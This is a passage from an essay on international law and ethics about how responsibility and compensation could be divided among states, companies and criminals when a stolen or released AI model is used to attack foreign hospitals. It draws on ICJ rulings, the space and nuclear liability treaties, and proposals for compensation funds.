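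Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue more broadly, in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, that international law already requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk that it causes human extinction. They rely on the human right to life and on the *precautionary principle*, under which uncertainty about a grave danger is no reason to delay preventing it. On their view, states must act even though nobody knows how likely extinction is.

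They treat the precautionary principle as a general principle of international law, but acknowledge that lawyers still debate its content. C would also face the problem that states owe most human rights duties to people within their jurisdiction, and C's patients are outside A's. The shutdown of some hospitals is also a far smaller harm than extinction. The argument helps C most with open release, which nobody can reverse. For theft and export, C hardly needs a principle about uncertain dangers, since the danger was well documented by 2026.

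In March 2026, Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, argued that responsibility for AI in cyber operations should depend on effects, causation and reasonable foreseeability, because nobody can reconstruct what an opaque system or its operators intended. If an adversary exploits a well-known weakness in a state's AI, for instance by corrupting its training data, Marques thinks the state cannot easily call this an unforeseeable intervening act, and that only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented attack might break the chain of causation.

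This fits theft, as it fits the decorator's unlocked door, better than the toolkit's remark that a leak is a remote cause because somebody else has to misuse the tools. The Commission also says that the causal link required for compensation may depend on whether the harm was the kind the broken rule was meant to prevent. But Marques is writing about AI that states themselves use. Foreseeability can connect a breach to the damage, but it cannot create the obligation, so C would still have to name a duty that A broke when the company lost the weights.

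*From Compute to Coercion* (2026), a conference paper, sets out what diligence could require in practice, focusing on companies that rent out the computers on which people train and run AI. These companies owe no general duty of due diligence under international law, but a state that does owe one could meet it by regulating them. The state could require them to identify their customers, keep records, report defined kinds of high-risk activity and suspend access in certain cases. The rules would be stricter where the likely harm was worse and the company had more control.

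This approach could shift the main burden away from A. Suppose B uses A's stolen model to attack C from rented computers in D, the rich country that never built a model. If D's government learns of the attack, C has a better claim against D than against A under the *Corfu Channel* principle, because the attack comes from D's territory. D could order the rental company to cut B off, while A could only warn D and C and explain what the model can do.

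## Dividing the responsibility and compensating the victims

Suppose that country C overcomes these legal obstacles, or that state A agrees to arbitration. The arbitrators find that A was careless and judge it to be 25 per cent at fault for the attack and gang B 75 per cent. B has hidden its money, and nobody can make it pay. The hospitals have lost 100 million dollars. Some widely used rules would make A pay the whole 100 million, though A's lawyers will say that it owes only 25 million.

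### Why blame has no fixed total

If Blomberg is right to reject the "pie model", A and B do not divide a fixed amount of blame, so B's guilt does not reduce A's. They would still divide the damages, because the loss is a fixed sum. If A and B each paid the full 100 million dollars, the hospitals would profit by 100 million. The ICJ's *Judgment of 9 February 2022*, on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo, confirms that payments between states should compensate the victim and not punish the wrongdoer.

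The figure of 25 per cent therefore reflects how badly A behaved compared with B, so that the arbitrators can divide the cost of compensation between them. It does not mean that A caused 25 million dollars of the damage. If B could not have attacked without A's carelessness, A could have prevented the whole loss.

Punishments such as prison, dismissal and public disgrace need not be divided in the same way as compensation. *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* suggests that when such a weapon breaks the laws of war, the company that designed it might compensate the victims while the commander's career suffers and other people face criminal charges. In the hospital case, B's members could go to prison and A's minister could lose her job, but only A's treasury could pay for the hospitals.

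### Who pays when the gang cannot

The table shows what each rule would mean for the hospitals, in millions of dollars. B pays nothing under any of them.

| Rule | A pays | C's hospitals bear | A would pay if it were not at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for A and B as causes | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Shares by fault | 25 | 75 | 0 |
| Full liability of each party at fault | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Liability without fault | 100 | 0 | 100 |
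| Liability without fault, capped at 60 | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Causal contribution gives the arbitrators no objective way to divide the compensation, because the attack needed both A's model and B's decision, and nothing in the facts makes either one a larger part of the cause. Equal shares would be arbitrary and would depend on how many causes the arbitrators counted. If they also counted the factory that made the chips, A's share would fall from half to a third, although A had done nothing differently.

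Dividing responsibility by fault avoids this problem, since the factory did nothing wrong. But it has an odd result when the main wrongdoer can't pay. If B turned out to have been crueller than anyone thought, and the arbitrators raised its share from 75 to 95 per cent, A would owe only 5 million dollars, though its carelessness and the hospitals' losses hadn't changed.

Under full liability, which lawyers call *joint and several liability*, C can collect everything from A, and A gets a claim against B for B's share of 75 million. That claim is worthless here, so A bears the loss instead of the hospitals. This seems fairer, because A was at fault and the hospitals were not. A also has police and intelligence services that can look for B's money.

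A can object that a state only 1 per cent at fault might have to pay for everything. To avoid this, some American states impose full liability only on a defendant whose share of fault passes a threshold, often 50 per cent. Under that rule, A would owe only 25 million. But under an exception in the Restatement (Third), the summary of American law, a person who carelessly fails to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing owes the wrongdoer's share as well as their own. The exception fits the theft version well, because the risk of theft is the reason for guarding the weights.

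Full liability is less harsh on A if another party at fault can pay part of the damages. Suppose B attacked from rented computers in country D, and D's government ignored a warning. The arbitrators put A's fault at 25 per cent, D's at 15 and B's at 60. C can collect the full 100 million from A, which can then recover part of it from D. If A and D split B's unpaid share in proportion to their own fault, A pays 62.5 million (25 ÷ 40 of the total) and D pays 37.5 million.

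### Floridi's cyclists and boats

The philosopher Luciano Floridi defends a stricter rule than any of these about who is responsible. In *Faultless responsibility* (2016), he considers harm that results from many acts, each harmless in itself. By default, he holds every agent that helped cause the harm "equally and maximally responsible", regardless of intent. An agent can avoid responsibility by showing that it was not involved, and circumstances can justify a smaller share.

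He illustrates this with two Dutch cases. Dutch law lets two cyclists ride side by side, but not three. In 1948 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held all three cyclists in such a row responsible, including the two who had been riding lawfully until the third joined them, because any of them could easily have corrected the situation. In 1931 it had reached the opposite result about boats. Three could lawfully moor side by side on a river, and when a fourth tied up next to them, only the fourth was responsible, because the others could not easily move.

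Floridi wants to prevent harm rather than punish it. If everyone knows in advance that they will all answer for the result, they have a reason to restrain one another. He concedes that cautious people may withdraw while reckless ones carry on. This is a danger in an AI race, where a careful company might stop publishing its models and leave the field to a careless one.

His rule does not cover B, because B's attack was harmful in itself. It fits better where several companies each publish a slightly more capable model and the releases together make attacks on hospitals much more likely. Even in that case, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, find it hard to blame a toolmaker for what it could not have foreseen. They imagine a hacking tool whose good safeguards become useless years later, when a user connects it to a more powerful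 model. The maker's part in causing the resulting harm is a weak basis for blaming it.

The rule also doesn't divide compensation among the contributors, since it gives each of them full responsibility. *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability* makes a similar point about distributed responsibility in general, which leaves open how much each party bears. The Dutch cases are more useful for deciding who must act. An exporter that can close B's account is like a cyclist who can drop back. After a theft, A is more like the owner of a moored boat, because it can no longer withdraw the model.

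### What Uganda had to pay

The ICJ had to decide compensation for harm by armed groups after Uganda's war in the Congo between 1998 and 2003. Uganda's army had occupied the district of Ituri and supported rebels elsewhere. In February 2022 the Court ordered Uganda to pay 325 million dollars. According to The Phnom Penh Post, 225 million of this was for harm to people, 40 million for property and 60 million for natural resources.

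The Court treated Ituri differently from the rest of the country. As the occupier, Uganda had a duty to prevent abuses there by anyone, including rebels acting on their own. The Court therefore required Uganda to pay for harm that third parties did in Ituri unless Uganda could prove that its own failures had not caused it. Uganda cited the ruling that had left Bosnia without compensation, but the Court replied that that case was not comparable to an occupation. Outside Ituri, Uganda owed nothing for harm done by groups that it neither controlled nor had a duty to watch. For rebels it had supported, the Court asked whether the support was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of each kind of damage.

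A does not occupy C, so it is closer to Uganda's position outside Ituri. C has a better argument for reversing the burden of proof in the export version, where B's commands ran on servers in A and only the company has the full record. The ICJ accepts that the burden can shift when the accused state is better placed to establish the facts. C could ask A to prove that closing the account sooner would not have helped, though this would extend what the Court did for Ituri.

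The Congo also claimed compensation for 45 per cent of the damage that Uganda had caused together with states and groups Uganda did not support. It derived the figure from how much Congolese territory was under Ugandan influence, and the Court found no basis for it in law or fact. C's claim would probably fail too if it sought 45 per cent of its losses because A owned 45 per cent of the world's AI computers. But the Court added that a state is not excused just because the harm had other causes. In some situations one contributor may have to pay for all the damage, as Albania did for the mines in the *Corfu Channel* case, and in others each contributor pays a part. The Court gave no general rule for deciding which applies.

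The Court awarded the Congo about 3 per cent of the more than 11 billion dollars it had sought from Uganda, and nothing for the 5.7 billion it claimed for damage to its economy as a whole. Much of the evidence had disappeared in the 20 years since the war, so the Court awarded overall sums based on reasonable estimates. C's hospitals should therefore record their costs from the first day. The Court let Uganda pay in five yearly instalments, the last due in September 2026, according to Ventura's *Introductory Note to Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*. Uganda's foreign minister called the ruling unfair and wrong, as Athumani (2022) reported in *Uganda Rejects UN Court Ruling It Must Compensate DRC for Invasion*.

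### Satellites and nuclear reactors

For a few dangerous technologies, states have agreed to rules that do not require proof of fault. Under the *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (1972), a state that launches an object into space is "absolutely liable" for damage it does on the ground. The launching states include the one whose territory was used for the launch, so a government is liable even if a private company carried out the launch. If several states took part, the victim may claim full compensation from any of them. The treaty excuses a launching state only if the claimant's side was grossly negligent or intended to cause damage, so sabotage by an outsider is not an excuse. A similar rule for AI would make A pay the whole 100 million dollars in all three versions of the hospital case.

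The *Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* (1963) makes the operator of a nuclear plant liable instead of the state. The operator remains liable for material from its plant until another operator takes it over. A thief does not count as an operator, so the original operator remains liable after a theft. The treaty excuses the operator for damage caused by war or insurrection, but not for theft. It also sets a time limit of at most twenty years after the theft for claims over stolen material, which would make little sense if theft ended liability. For AI, a similar rule would make the company pay for B's attack no matter how well it had guarded the weights. A itself would pay only through any public fund it had set up.

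States had several reasons for accepting these rules, and they apply to AI to different degrees.

- *The victims accepted no risk.* Orbital Radar's *Liability Convention* gives this reason for the strict rule on satellites, and it applies equally to C's patients.
- *Fault is hard to prove.* The IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage*, a guide by the UN's nuclear agency, gives this reason along with the special dangers of nuclear power. C would have as much trouble proving what went wrong inside a foreign laboratory.
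- *The source is easy to identify.* Only a few states launch satellites, and a reactor stays in one place. C may never find out whose model B used, especially if B downloaded it and altered it.
- *The industry needed a limit on its liability.* American companies hesitated to build reactors until a 1957 law combined private insurance with government cover. AI companies have already invested enormous sums without such a bargain, so they have less reason to accept strict liability in exchange for a cap.

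The first two reasons favour a strict rule for AI, while the third makes such a rule hard to apply and the fourth makes it hard to negotiate. A cap would also leave victims of the largest attacks with most of their losses. The 1997 nuclear treaties require a state to make available at least 300 million special drawing rights (a unit based on several currencies), and an international fund could roughly double that. The total was worth about 820 million dollars at May 2020 rates, which is eight times the losses of C's hospitals but only about 8 per cent of the 10 billion dollars of damage that NotPetya did.

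### Proposals for cyberattacks and AI

A state might also have to pay for cross-border harm even if no special treaty requires it and the state broke no law. Walton (2017), in *Duties Owed*, proposes this for cyberattacks that a state sponsors but that fall short of force or unlawful intervention, such as the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, which the United States blamed on North Korea. She bases her proposal on a customary duty to prevent and redress harm across borders. The harm must be serious and have a close causal link to the state's activity, but the link need not be physical, so C would not have to argue about whether anything physical crossed its border. But Walton is writing about the state behind an attack, and C would have to extend her proposal to a state that only fostered the attacker's tool. She also acknowledges that such liability is controversial.

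Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, looks for ways to compensate victims of cross-border AI harm. She compares nuclear liability with other arrangements, including the no-fault funds that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines. She expects AI to need a mix of strict liability, shared funds and international insurance, but deliberately proposes no particular scheme. One difficulty is deciding who should pay first, because a nuclear operator is usually a large company, whereas the firm that builds a product on someone else's AI model may be a small start-up in a poor country.

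Tran also asks why the public should insure a private industry that keeps its profits. She finds public money easier to justify when a government is heavily involved in the risky activity or benefits directly from it. A state racing to develop AI usually does both.

A scheme modelled on the nuclear fund could work even when nobody can tell whose model an attacker used. More than 90 per cent of the nuclear fund's money comes from countries with nuclear power, in proportion to their generating capacity, and half of the fund is reserved for damage across borders. An AI fund could collect 90 per cent of its money in proportion to each state's AI computing power and the rest from all states. If A had half the world's AI computing power, it would provide about 45 of C's 100 million dollars, plus a small part of the last 10 million. C would not have to prove anything about A's conduct.

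A careful state would then help pay for a careless rival's mistakes. The fund could reduce this unfairness by charging states less if inspectors found their laboratories secure, much as insurers charge careful drivers less. Tran doubts that racing states would agree to such a fund, because each has an incentive to leave the risk with other countries. Smaller states could still start one among themselves and ask for contributions in return for access to their markets.

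### Duties once the capability has spread

Compensation comes only after hospitals have closed, and State A can do more good before then. Once it learns that someone has stolen a dangerous model, or that a published one is more dangerous than anyone thought, it should warn the people at risk. To make the warning useful, it should explain what the model can do and which systems it attacks best. It can give the details to hospitals and software makers first if publishing them immediately would help criminals more than the people at risk.

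A should also *help victims defend themselves*, especially if they cannot afford to do so alone. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 while using Claude Mythos Preview, compared with an average of 21.5 a month the year before. A could give C's hospitals and their suppliers similar help, along with engineers to install the fixes. But Happe and colleagues note that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to that model. If a government keeps the best defensive tool from foreign hospitals to preserve its lead, it has to count the resulting harm among the downsides of racing.

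Suppose the thief has a 50 per cent chance of shutting down C's hospitals, and A can cut this to 20 per cent by spending 5 million dollars on warnings and repairs. C's expected loss falls from 50 million to 20 million dollars, and this reduction of 30 million is six times what A spends. A state that refuses to spend the 5 million has little excuse if the attack succeeds.

Finally, A should *help stop the misuser*. It can close accounts and seize servers on its own territory, trace payments, and share what its intelligence services know. It should normally ask D to act against computers in D instead of breaking into them itself, which could harm people there and give C a second wrongdoer to deal with.

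### Paying without admitting fault

A's lawyers may worry that a warning or an offer of help will look like an admission of fault. The Space Liability Convention offers a model for dealing with this. If a falling object endangers many people, the treaty's parties, especially the launching state, must consider giving rapid help if the harmed state asks. Doing so does not affect anyone's legal rights or obligations.

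Governments have also paid compensation without accepting liability. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, with radioactive fallout, and one of the crew died. The United States paid Japan 2 million dollars the next year but described the payment as voluntary and unrelated to legal liability. After its satellite Cosmos 954 scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada, the Soviet Union agreed to a settlement in 1981 and paid 3 million Canadian dollars, about half of what Canada had claimed, without accepting liability.

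A payment like this can settle A's debt if it is large enough and C accepts it as a full settlement. C may well prefer 80 million dollars now to ten years of argument over 100 million. If A has already spent 10 million on repairing the hospitals, it can fairly subtract that from what it owes. But a gift lets A choose the amount, and C cannot rely on another after the next attack.

Paying compensation does not settle the question of blame, because it does not change whether A's ministers ignored warnings. An admission of fault also has practical value for C, because a government that says what went wrong finds it harder to leave the same weakness in place. C could give up the admission in return for outside inspections of the company's security, which would protect C's patients better than an apology. Liability without fault makes such a bargain easier, because A can pay what it owes while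 denying that it was careless.

### The taxpayers who did not choose the race

A's treasury gets its money from taxpayers. Many of them never voted for the race, some campaigned against it, and others were children when it began. It seems unfair to make them pay for what ministers, companies and criminals did.

But if A does not pay, the loss stays with C's patients and hospitals, who had even less say in the race. As Collins and Lawford-Smith argue, asking A's citizens to pay does not mean blaming them. Their paying also spreads the loss over more people. If A has 50 million taxpayers, a loss of 100 million dollars costs them an average of 2 dollars each. If the hospitals serve 500,000 people in C, leaving the loss with those people costs them an average of 200 dollars each.

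A's citizens may also have benefited from the race, for example through better medicine or higher wages. This reply is weaker for someone who lost her job to AI, and weaker still in a dictatorship, where nobody can claim the citizens authorised the policy. Both cases give A good reason to collect the money from the people who gained most. It could require AI companies to carry insurance, or tax their profits, before turning to ordinary taxpayers.

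The objection becomes more serious as the bill grows. Damage on the scale of NotPetya would cost each of A's 50 million taxpayers 200 dollars, and a poor state might have to close its own hospitals to pay for another state's. The ICJ left open whether a state's poverty should reduce what it owes, because it found that Uganda could afford the award, as The Independent reported. Paying in instalments would help. C has no strong claim to money that A needs to keep its own people alive, but few states that can afford to compete for leadership in AI are that poor.

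A citizen who opposed the race still has a grievance against her own government. She can demand that the companies pay first and that the ministers responsible resign. But she already pays for roads and wars that she voted against, and her grievance does not justify making a patient in C pay for the harm.
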